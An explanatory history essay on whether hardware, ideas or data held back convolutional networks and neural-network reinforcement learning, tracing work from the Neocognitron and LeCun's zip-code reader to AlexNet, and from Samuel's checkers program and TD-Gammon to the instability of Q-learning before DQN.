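# Did ideas or hardware lag? Convolutional networks, deep reinforcement learning and the timing of AI breakthroughs

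## The question and the terms it needs

Convolutional networks and reinforcement learning with neural networks are two of the methods behind the best-known AI successes of 2012 to 2017, but both are much older than those successes. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

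In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes from the US mail. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition in recognising objects in photographs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a newsletter history of the period, dates the boom from that win, 23 years after the zip code work. Reinforcement learning had a similar gap. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. By late 1991, with some hand-made features, it was losing only about a quarter of a point per game to world-class players. The next famous result of this kind came in 2013, when DeepMind's DQN network learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

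The question is what the field was waiting for in those two decades: faster computers, missing ideas, or data and software.

### Neural networks, weights and convolutions

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by its own weight (an adjustable number), adds up the products and passes the sum through a squashing function, which keeps the output within a fixed range. For example, a unit with inputs 1.0 and 0.5 and weights 0.8 and −0.4 has a weighted sum of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The usual squashing function of the 1980s, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns 0.6 into 0.65.

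Training means finding good weights. If the right output for those two inputs is 1, we can measure the error as the squared difference between the output and 1. Calculus shows that the error changes at a rate of about −0.16 with the first weight and −0.08 with the second, whose input is half as large. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error. Raising each weight by half the size of its rate changes the weights to 0.88 and −0.36 and lifts the output from 0.65 to 0.67. Repeating this over thousands of examples shrinks the errors.

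That is easy with one unit. In a network of several layers, a weight in the middle affects the output only through the units after it, and in the 1960s nobody knew an efficient way to train such a network. Backpropagation solved this problem. It computes the figures for the last layer's weights first, then uses the chain rule to derive each earlier layer's figures from those of the layer after it, so a single backward sweep covers every weight. A 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the procedure popular, though Understanding AI notes that others had found the basic idea before them.

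A convolution applies the same few weights at each position across an image. Suppose a row of pixels is 0 0 0 1 1 1, dark on the left and light on the right, and a filter has the two weights −1 and +1. The filter slides along the row, multiplying and adding at each position, and produces 0 0 1 0 0. The 1 marks the edge. If the edge were somewhere else, the 1 would move with it, and the network would not need to learn new weights.

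The zip-code network worked this way in two dimensions, using filters of 5 by 5 pixels whose weights it learned by backpropagation. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reports 64,660 connections but only 9,760 independent numbers to learn. Sharing weights therefore reduces how many numbers the network must learn from its data, but not the amount of arithmetic, because each connection still requires a multiplication and an addition.

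### Rewards and value functions

Every training image for reading zip codes comes with the right answer, but in reinforcement learning the learner receives only a reward, a score from its surroundings that often arrives long after the action that earned it. In backgammon, the reward is a win or a loss at the end of the game. A game between people normally runs to 50 or 60 moves, and the learner has to work out which moves deserve credit for the result.

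The standard way to handle this is with a value function, which estimates the reward still to come from any situation. For example, a backgammon position with a value of 0.6 is one from which the player can expect to win six games in ten. A program with a good value function can play well by trying each legal move, estimating the value of the resulting position, and choosing the move with the highest value. TD-Gammon's value function was a neural network that took the board as input and produced the expected outcome as output. DQN used Q-learning, which instead estimates a value for each action in each situation.

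What remains is how to learn such a function when the result comes so late. Temporal-difference learning adjusts each prediction towards the one made a step later. If the network puts a position at 0.50 and, one move on, puts the new position at 0.60, the first estimate was probably too low, and the program nudges it up to perhaps 0.51. Tesauro gives the full rule for changing the weights w after step t:

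w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σₖ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k), with k running from 1 to t

Here Y(t) is the estimate at step t and α is a small step size. The term ∇Y(k) lists the rates at which the estimate at step k changes with each weight, which backpropagation computes. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 0 the correction applies only to the latest estimate, while at λ = 1 it applies at full strength to every earlier estimate in the game. After the last move, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), so it enters the calculation at the end of each game and its influence spreads back to earlier positions over many games.

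TD-Gammon thus uses backpropagation in the same way as the zip-code network, except that its target is its own next estimate instead of a human label.

### Hardware lag and idea lag

A hardware lag occurs when somebody has published an idea but computers are not yet fast or cheap enough for it to succeed. In an idea lag, the computers are sufficient but nobody has yet found the method needed.

One way to tell a lag in hardware from a lag in ideas is to ask what the researchers of 1990 could have done with either the machines or the methods of 2012. If they would have succeeded with their own methods on the later machines, the hardware lagged. If they would have succeeded with the later methods on their own machines, the ideas lagged. If neither change would have been enough alone, both lagged or something else was missing. The answer also depends on what counts as "the idea", which could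 mean the outline of a convolutional network or all the details of AlexNet. The two lags are not independent, because a better method can reduce the compute (the amount of arithmetic) that a given success requires.

There are three competing views of what delayed the breakthroughs. The hardware view is that the essential methods were in print by the early 1990s, but machines could not yet run them at a useful size. The ideas view is that the networks of that time would have disappointed even on the machines of 2012, because nobody had yet worked out how to train large ones reliably. The data and tools view attributes the delay to a lack of large labelled datasets and of software that let ordinary researchers program fast chips. Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of the ImageNet dataset, combined elements of all three in an interview quoted by Understanding AI, where she described 2012 as the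 moment when neural networks, big data and graphics chips first converged.

### How to count training compute

To test the hardware view one needs to know how much arithmetic a result took. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers, and for a network that learns from a fixed set of examples the count is:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the examples

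The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 covers the forward pass, which computes the output, and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) gives operation counts that explain the difference. In the forward pass, each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, it needs two of each, one pair to work out the change in the weight and one to carry the error to the previous layer.

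The zip-code network has about 64,000 multiply-adds, and LeCun's group ran 7,291 training images through it 23 times:

64,000 × 2 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

OpenAI applied the same formula to AlexNet and got about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly seven million times as much. A convenient unit for runs of this size is the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training AlexNet took 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

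These figures are estimates. The zip-code figure falls by about a tenth after correcting for connections from the input, which have no earlier layer to pass an error back to. OpenAI also checked the AlexNet figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed 33% utilisation, which gave 0.0058. It aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three for results since 2012 and within a factor of ten for older ones.

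Estimating computation takes more care for reinforcement learning, because the program has to play as well as learn. TD-Gammon scored every legal move before choosing one, and a typical roll of the dice allows about 20. It therefore ran about 20 forward passes for each backward pass, so the plain formula would underestimate its computation by roughly a factor of seven.

### Four senses of "the hardware existed"

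People who say that the computers were or were not available in 1990 can mean four things by "available": that a fast enough machine existed, that a laboratory could afford to buy one, that a laboratory could get enough time on one for a single training run, or that it could get enough time for the many failed runs that come before a good one.

The world's best machine was far faster than an ordinary one. Witbrock and Zagha wrote a backpropagation program for GF11, an experimental IBM supercomputer, and compared its speed with published and privately reported figures for other machines. They measured speed in connections per second, counting a forward and a backward pass together. The zip-code run required about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ connections in total, so dividing that number by a machine's speed gives the time the run would have taken on it.

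| Machine (speeds as of 1989) | Million connections per second | Time for the zip-code run |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 3/160 workstation | 0.034 | 3.7 days |
| Convex C-1 | 1.8 | 1.7 hours |
| Cray-2 supercomputer | 7 | 26 minutes |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 | 4.5 minutes |
| GF11 | 901 | 12 seconds |

The top row is realistic, because the actual run took LeCun and colleagues three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation. The bottom row is too favorable to GF11. The machine reached that speed by adding up the weight changes over the whole training set and applying them once per pass, whereas LeCun's group changed the weights after every image and found that this made learning much faster. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that GF11 would drop to about 180 million connections per second if it updated the weights every 512 examples. At that speed, the zip-code run would still take one minute.

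In 1989 an experimental computer at an IBM research centre was thousands of times faster than the one on LeCun's desk, but there was only one, and almost no researchers could use it. When the measurements were made in August 1989, only 356 of its 566 processors were fully usable, and its disk system was not working. Its processors could not divide, so the program had to look up values of the squashing function in a table.

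The machine available to a laboratory was a workstation. Tesauro's backgammon program also ran on one, an IBM RS/6000 according to the trade outlet Tech Monitor. By 2012, laboratories could afford graphics cards made for video games, and AlexNet trained on two of them in five to six days.

Those five to six days, like LeCun's three, are the time for one run, and research takes many. LeCun and colleagues also tried versions with fewer filters, which did worse, and networks without shared weights, which did even worse. At three days each, ten full-sized runs on one workstation take a month. Witbrock and Zagha report that a typical run on the Convex C-1 took about a week in a project on recognising spoken digits, which was preparation for work on continuous English speech. They thought a program several orders of magnitude faster might permit a serious attempt at continuous speech. A later automated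 search for a good network design trained 12,800 candidate networks, and OpenAI estimated that it used at least 22 petaflop/s-days in total, though each candidate needed less than a third of AlexNet's compute.

Slow machines also affect which ideas people pursue. Alex Waibel had a speech network of about 18,000 connections that took 18 days to train on an Alliant mini-supercomputer. According to LeCun and colleagues, this led him to suggest building the network from smaller ones, each trained separately. That was sensible given his computer, but with a faster one he might have worked on something else. The phrase "idea lag" can therefore mislead. If a method is missing because computers were too slow for the failed runs that would have led to it, its absence will look like a lack of ideas even though hardware was partly responsible.

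## Convolutional networks from 1979 to 2012

Kunihiko Fukushima ran into the limits of his computer while testing the Neocognitron, the first network with a convolutional layout. He worked at the Tokyo laboratories of the broadcaster NHK and wanted a program that could recognise a character anywhere in its field of view. Most optical readers of the 1970s had to move each character to a standard position first, which is hard when the image is noisy or distorted. He published preliminary reports on the network in 1979 and a full paper in 1980.

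### The Neocognitron

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) took its layout from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual system, in which cells that detect a feature at one spot feed cells that detect it anywhere nearby. The network alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. Each S-cell takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 positions in the layer before it, and all the S-cells in one plane use the same weights at different positions, so each plane performs a convolution. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, so a pattern can shift a little without changing the C-cell's output. The network had an input of 16 by 16 pixels, followed by three pairs of S- and C-layers with 24 planes per layer. Each C-cell in the last layer received input, through the earlier layers, from the whole image.

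For each image, the Neocognitron found the most active S-cells, at most one per plane, and strengthened the connections that had just carried a signal to them. It then made the same change to every other cell in the same plane. Fukushima called this "learning without a teacher" because nobody told the program which character it was looking at. The program also did not use backpropagation to send errors back from the output, so the early filters could not adjust to improve the final answer.

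Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated only its own cell in the last layer, even when he shifted or distorted it. The network also learned to tell apart X, Y, T and Z, which share strokes. It could learn all ten digits, but only with careful tuning, and small changes in the settings or in how he presented the digits had a critical effect. He expected that using more than 24 planes per layer would solve this problem, but he had not tried it because his computer did not have enough memory.

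The size of Fukushima's network suggests that hardware was not the only constraint. The layer sizes in his paper imply about 1.2 million connections, nearly 20 times as many as in LeCun's 1989 zip-code network. But Fukushima's network had too little training and no way to correct its mistakes. It was trained on 100 images, while LeCun's was trained on 167,693, counting repeats.

### Training the filters with backpropagation

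Researchers first combined convolution and backpropagation for speech recognition. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits Alex Waibel with doing so in 1987. Schmidhuber is a neural network researcher and is himself a party to several disputes over credit. LeCun's group at Bell Labs applied the combination to images in 1989.

The zip-code network took in a digit scaled to 16 by 16 pixels. Its first hidden layer had 12 feature maps of 8 by 8 units, and all the units in a map shared one filter. The second had 12 maps of 4 by 4 units, each connected to eight of the first layer's maps. In both layers, neighbouring units took input from patches two positions apart, which halved the resolution at each step. A layer of 30 units followed, then an output layer of 10, one per digit. After its three days of training, the network misclassified 10 of the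 7,291 training digits and 102 of the 2,007 test digits, a test error rate of 5.0%.

LeCun and colleagues also trained an ordinary network with a single hidden layer of 40 units, each connected to every pixel. It misread 8.1% of the test digits. It had 10,690 weights and the convolutional network had 9,760, so the convolutional network's advantage did not come from having more weights. The convolutional network did require more arithmetic, because it had six times as many connections. The group's previous system had also used convolution, with filters laboriously designed by hand, and the learned filters did slightly better.

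*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described a second network that separated the two jobs, as Fukushima had, by following each layer of filters with a layer that averaged blocks of four units. It had more connections than the first network (98,442) but only 2,578 independent weights, and it took about three days to train on a SPARCstation 1. It misread 3.4% of a test set that included printed digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, about 4.6% of which it misread, so the gain over the first network was small. About half of the errors came from faulty separation of one digit from the next, which happened before the image reached the network, so more training would not have fixed them.

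Running a trained network took far less computation than training it. With a signal-processing board in an ordinary PC, the group could capture and classify 10 to 12 digits a second, so the method was practical even though training runs took three days.

### Cheque readers and the loss of interest

By the mid-1990s AT&T and its subsidiaries were widely using convolutional networks to read documents. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, estimates that by the late 1990s his team's system was reading 10% to 20% of all bank cheques in the United States. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, compared convolutional networks with other methods of reading handwritten characters. Their document-reading network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, according to Understanding AI.

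Convolutional networks were commercially successful on small images of characters well before 2012, but attempts to use them on larger, more complex images went badly.

Bell Labs had meanwhile built special chips for neural networks. One, ANNA, could run a network of 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time. It came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but the engineers chose software on standard signal processors instead. LeCun concludes that the performance of a complete system matters much more than raw speed. ANNA also sped up reading characters rather than training, which was the slow part of the research.

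Machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks from the mid-1990s. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who was a sceptic at the time, recalled an inside joke from the period in his 2017 preface to the AlexNet paper in Communications of the ACM. The joke was that putting "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances at NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference.

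Slow hardware was one reason convolutional networks didn't break through sooner. A typical Unix workstation ran at about 10 million floating-point operations per second, and by LeCun's account training a simple network to recognize handwritten characters could take weeks. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken about 1,500 years.

Labelled data were also scarce outside a few tasks such as handwriting and speech. Caltech 101, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li assembled as a doctoral student, had 9,000 images in 101 categories. LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, collected far more, 194,400 images, but all of them showed the same 50 toys from different angles and in different light. A network trained on them would see very little of the variety in ordinary photographs. (LeCun adds a third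 reason, the lack of shared software.)

Researchers also had other methods that worked. Many moved to support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the nearest examples. Vision researchers concentrated on hand-designed features, and Malik writes that before 2012 the mainstream did not believe neural networks could compete with these. There was some evidence for this view, since support vector machines won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, though the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

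Around 2003 Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio set out to revive interest in neural networks. By 2007 they had drawn a number of researchers back, mainly with results from unsupervised pre-training. In this method each layer first learns to represent unlabelled data, then backpropagation trains the whole network on the task. Schmidhuber had published a version of the method in 1991. He writes that before 2010 many researchers thought networks with many layers could not be trained without unsupervised pre-training.

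### Graphics processors

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip on a video-game graphics card, does many simple calculations at the same time. This suits neural networks, which mostly repeat the same multiplication and addition over many units. Schmidhuber dates the first use of GPUs for neural networks to 2004, when Jung and Oh used one to speed up a network with few layers.

In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard of Microsoft ran convolutional networks for reading documents on a GPU. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as straightforward code on an ordinary processor. Most of that speed-up was available without new hardware, because they also made the ordinary processor's code 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast by rearranging each convolution into one large matrix multiplication and computing it with a well-tuned library.

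The gains from GPUs grew quickly. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford reported training large networks up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core processor. This cut the training time for a four-layer network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. These were deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data by pre-training, rather than convolutional networks, but they had more weights than AlexNet would have in 2012.

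In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, trained an ordinary network with many layers without pre-training or convolution. They used plain backpropagation on a GPU and large numbers of slightly deformed digits. The network reached an error of 0.35% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. At least on this task, a fast chip and enough deformed images could replace pre-training, which many had seen as the idea that deep networks needed.

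The group turned to convolutional networks in 2011. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues wrote that computing speed was still a limiting factor because designers usually set the networks' many building blocks by trial and error. To test designs systematically, they built a GPU version that ran 10 to 60 times faster than their CPU version. On MNIST the test error fell to 2.42% after one pass through the training images, 0.97% after three and 0.48% after 17.

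The resulting network, which Schmidhuber calls DanNet, won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and medical imaging. It did better than people in the traffic sign contest. Schmidhuber lists its improvement there as 68.0%, compared with 41.4% for AlexNet on ImageNet. AlexNet's figure matches the percentage by which its error was lower than the runner-up's, so by that measure DanNet won by a larger margin.

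Few computer vision researchers changed course, however. LeCun recalls that the field also largely ignored record results from convolutional networks in segmentation and pedestrian detection. Malik, who regarded MNIST as a toy, remembers telling Hinton that convincing computer vision researchers would take results on the real-world datasets they used themselves.

### AlexNet

Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever produced such a result in 2012. Their network, described in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and has eight layers of weights. The first five layers are convolutional, with 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in the first, 256 of 5 by 5 in the second, and 384, 384 and 256 of 3 by 3 in the other three. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each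 small block, follows three of these layers. The last three layers are fully connected and have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, with one unit per category in the final layer.

The network has 60 million weights. Only about 4% of them are in the convolutional layers, but those layers account for about 90% of the arithmetic because each filter runs at every position in the image.

Krizhevsky trained the network on 1.2 million labelled images, going through them about 90 times in five to six days. He used two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Because the whole network didn't fit in one card's memory, he put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers.

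AlexNet also relied on three other techniques:

- **ReLU**, the rectified linear unit, replaces the squashing function. It outputs zero if the weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. A squashing function flattens out for large inputs, so the corrections that backpropagation sends through it shrink to almost nothing. ReLU avoids this for positive sums.
- **Dropout** switches off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others being there.
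- **Data augmentation** makes extra training examples by cutting random patches out of each image, mirroring them and shifting their colours.

Dropout and augmentation both counter overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. AlexNet was very prone to overfitting because it had 50 weights for every training image.

The ImageNet competition ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. In 2012, AlexNet's error was 15.3% and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error of 18.2%, so it alone would have provided about eight points of the eleven-point lead. On the 2010 test images, a single network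 had an error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best previously published result.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they changed or removed one part of the network and measured the effect. The table below gives top-1 error, the percentage of images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| ReLU instead of a squashing function (small test network) | Reached 25% training error six times faster |
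| Full network on two GPUs, compared with half as many convolutional filters on one | Top-1 error down 1.7 points, top-5 down 1.2 |
| Normalising each output by those of neighbouring filters | Top-1 down 1.4 points, top-5 down 1.2 |
| Overlapping the blocks in max-pooling | Top-1 down 0.4 points, top-5 down 0.3 |
| Shifting the colours of training images | Top-1 down by more than 1 point |
| Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers | Top-1 up by about 2 points |

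None of these effects comes near the eight-point lead, so no single part in the table explains the win. The paper gives no figures for removing dropout or the random patches, which may have mattered more. Krizhevsky and colleagues report substantial overfitting when either was left out, and say that without the patches they would have had to use much smaller networks. Some of the extra network size that the two GPUs made possible was therefore usable only with methods for controlling overfitting. Those methods had substitutes, though, and Malik writes that by 2017 newer techniques such as batch normalisation had made dropout less crucial.

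The ReLU result is an example of an idea substituting for faster hardware, since learning six times faster saves as much training time as using a machine six times as fast. However, the result comes from a four-layer network trained on small images, and the speedup for AlexNet itself could be different. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results further.

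### Who was first, and how old the parts were

The length of the delay depends on who made the first convolutional network, and the people involved disagree. LeCun writes that he developed it after joining Bell Labs in late 1988. Schmidhuber credits Fukushima with the basic architecture, and LeCun's team with improvements from 1989 on. According to Malik, Fukushima's network already had the convolutional structure, and convolutional networks as we know them began when LeCun trained that structure with backpropagation.

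Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a convolutional network. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues compared their layers to the Neocognitron, gave backpropagation as the notable difference, and credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. Waibel's claim is harder to dismiss, because his speech network also shared weights, with only 1,800 independent ones, and he trained it with backpropagation before LeCun's group trained theirs. LeCun's claim is stronger if it is limited to images. AlexNet came 33 years after Fukushima's first reports and 23 years after the zip-code network.

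A similar argument concerns GPUs. Schmidhuber stresses that DanNet was winning contests more than a year before AlexNet, which he calls a similar network. LeCun agrees that Krizhevsky was not the first and names Microsoft, Stanford and IDSIA among the earlier groups. He thinks Krizhevsky's contribution was code efficient enough for very large and very deep networks. Both men are writing partly about their own work. Schmidhuber acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest and leaves it to future historians to correct any bias.

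Backpropagation is older than 1986, the date popularly given for it. Schmidhuber traces the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and the proposal to train neural networks with it to Paul Werbos in 1982. For dropout, he points to Stephen Hanson's stochastic delta rule of 1990, which also trains a network with random disturbances. It is debatable whether the two are the same idea, so the table gives both dates.

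Most of the early dates below come from Schmidhuber. They mark when someone first published a component, which can be long before anyone knew how useful it was. For example, Fukushima described ReLU in 1969 and used it in the Neocognitron, but LeCun's group still chose a squashing function in 1989.

| Part of AlexNet | First appeared | Where |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1969 | Fukushima |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | Linnainmaa; Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982 |
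| Convolutional layout | 1979 | Fukushima's Neocognitron |
| Convolution trained by backpropagation | 1987 | Waibel, for speech; LeCun's group, for images, in 1989 |
| Max-pooling | 1990 | Yamaguchi, for speech; Weng, for images, in 1993 |
| Dropout | 1990 or 2012 | Hanson's stochastic delta rule; Hinton's group under the present name |
| Data augmentation | By 1998 | LeCun's group, with distorted digits |
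| GPU code | 2004 | Jung and Oh; for convolutional networks in 2006 |
| ImageNet | 2009 | Li's group |

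## Reinforcement learning with neural networks, from checkers to Go

In 1955, Arthur Samuel of IBM finished a checkers program that learned from its own games, and he showed it on television in February 1956. The program did not use a neural network, but reinforcement learning with neural networks grew out of it.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of features, such as each side's pieces and freedom of movement. It then chose the move with the best score, assuming the opponent would also choose well.

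The program learned the weights by comparing its score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead one turn later. If the later score was higher, it increased the weights of the features that had counted in its favour. This is the principle of temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988.

The principle has a weakness, because a program that gave every position the same score would be perfectly consistent but play terribly. Samuel prevented this by manually fixing how much a lead in pieces counted. TD-Gammon prevented it by using the result of each game.

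Samuel's program learned partly by self-play. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed during each game and adopted Alpha's weights if Alpha won. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and Samuel called the learning "quite erratic and none too stable". He had already found that some early oscillations came from comparing scores calculated before and after a change in the weights. A second series of games, in which the program introduced new features less often, went more smoothly.

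The program could become a better-than-average player in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. By the time of a second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, it was much stronger but still could not outplay checkers masters.

Samuel thought the computers of 1959 were fast enough for machine learning, but that knowledge of its basic principles was "still rudimentary". He did think hardware was holding back neural networks. The ones that people could build or simulate were so much smaller than an animal's that he expected a long wait for practical devices.

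### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's first backgammon network, Neurogammon, learned from recorded games between experts and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon learned instead from games against itself, using the temporal-difference rule. Its four outputs estimated the chances of a normal win and of a gammon (a win worth double) for each side.

At first the network's weights were random, so it played randomly, and a game could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games it had learned simple tactics such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. Subtler ideas took tens of thousands of games. The best network given only the raw board position had 40 hidden units (those between the input and the output) and trained on 200,000 games. It played about as well as Neurogammon, though it had learned without any expert examples.

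Tesauro also trained smaller networks. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) quotes the numbers of training games shown in the table, and the win rates come from Tesauro's reply, *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (Tesauro, 1998). Gammontool was a program from Sun, and Pubeval was a program that Tesauro trained on experts' preferences and released to the public.

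| Hidden units | Games of self-play | Wins against Gammontool | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| 40 | 200,000 | 65.5% | 60.2% |

Each row has twice the units and twice the games of the row above, so it took roughly four times the compute. Each step added about four to five percentage points. Tesauro expected larger networks and more training to bring further gains.

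TD-Gammon 1.0 added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the raw board. Version 2.0 had much more training and also evaluated the opponent's possible replies. It lost 7 points in 38 games against top players in 1992, or 0.18 points per game, compared with 0.25 for version 1.0. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. These are small samples for a game with so much luck, but Robertie's analysis also put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls because of the program's analysis.

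### Why the method did not carry over to chess and Go

Tesauro thought the dice helped in three ways:

- They took the program into a wide variety of positions. Without them, a program playing itself may explore only a narrow set of positions and settle on a bad strategy that works against itself.
- They helped to ensure that even random play reached an end, and so a reward. In a game without dice, two random players might go round in circles.
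- They made the value function smooth. A small change in a backgammon position usually changes the chance of winning only a little, whereas in chess it can turn a win into a loss.

He also found that the network first learned a linear function of the board, in which each feature has a fixed value regardless of the others. In backgammon, this function could beat a typical beginner. He guessed that in chess and Go, where a piece's value depends more on the pieces around it, a linear function might play worse than a beginner.

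Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair tested how much of the success came from the game itself by removing temporal-difference learning. They started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, added small random changes to make a challenger, and had the two play a few games. If the challenger won enough of them, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, and their best network reached about 45%. They concluded that Tesauro's learning method had helped but was not essential. In their view, backgammon is unusually easy to learn because the outcome stays uncertain. While the two sides can still hit each other's pieces, the chance of winning mostly stays between 15% and 85%, so nearly every move can affect the result.

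Tesauro replied that his network of the same size won 55.7% of its games against Pubeval. He put the difference between the two networks at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated their experiment, the weights stayed so small that the network was effectively linear. Backgammon therefore seems forgiving enough that even a crude method can learn to play passably, but temporal-difference learning produced much stronger play.

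Other researchers had less success with chess, Go and checkers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that this led to a widespread belief that TD-Gammon was a special case. But a shortage of compute could have caused the same failures. If chess needed a network a thousand times larger, a researcher in the 1990s would have seen the program play badly and had no practical way to find out why.

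### Why Q-learning with a neural network can diverge

TD-Gammon needed only the values of positions because the rules of backgammon determine the position each move leads to. A program that can't predict the results of its actions needs Q-learning, which estimates the values of the actions themselves. Combining Q-learning with a neural network created a new problem, because the estimates could grow without limit.

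This happens because the target includes the network's own estimate, so changing the weights also moves the target. Suppose a program has a single weight w and estimates the value of situation A as w and of situation B as 2w. A always leads to B, B ends the game, and there is never any reward, so the correct w is 0. The program discounts rewards by 10% per step. If w is 1, the target for A is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, above the current estimate of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises w by 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 0.08. That also raises the estimate for B, so the next target is higher still. Each update at A multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 of them w is above 2,000.

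An update at B would fix this, because the target there is 0 and one update cuts w by 40%. In ordinary play B follows every A, so w shrinks towards 0. The estimates diverge only if the program trains on A far more often than on B. Q-learning makes this imbalance possible because it is off-policy, meaning it learns the value of the best actions from experience gathered while taking other ones. Leemon Baird published work on this kind of divergence in 1995. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that nonlinear functions, such as neural networks, can also cause it.

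Mnih and colleagues describe two further difficulties. Consecutive steps in a game are very similar, so training on them in order gives the network a lopsided sample. The program's current estimates also determine its next training data. If moving left looks best, most of the new data will come from the left side of the screen, and this feedback can trap the program in bad play or make training diverge.

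In the lecture slides *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) says that for 20 years after TD-Gammon, many researchers tried to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks in other domains, but often got bad play or weights that went to infinity. Most of the field went back to linear functions, which had better guarantees, and worked on finding good features for them.

### Partial remedies before 2013

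Long-Ji Lin published one remedy, experience replay, in 1992 and 1993. The program stores each step it takes and trains on stored steps as well as new ones. Sampling at random from a large store mixes steps from many games, which makes the training steps less alike and evens out sudden changes in the program's behaviour. The program can also reuse each step many times, which matters if experience is hard to collect. Lin combined replay with Q-learning and a simple neural network, but his program received a short description of its situation rather than images.

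Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration, from 2005, dealt with the moving target. It computes targets for all the stored steps with the current network, keeps them fixed while it trains the network on them, then computes new targets and repeats. Each round is an ordinary supervised learning problem, but it goes through all the stored steps, so the computation per round grows with the amount of experience. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller applied the method to simple control tasks with camera images. They first trained a separate network to compress the images, without regard to which details mattered for the task.

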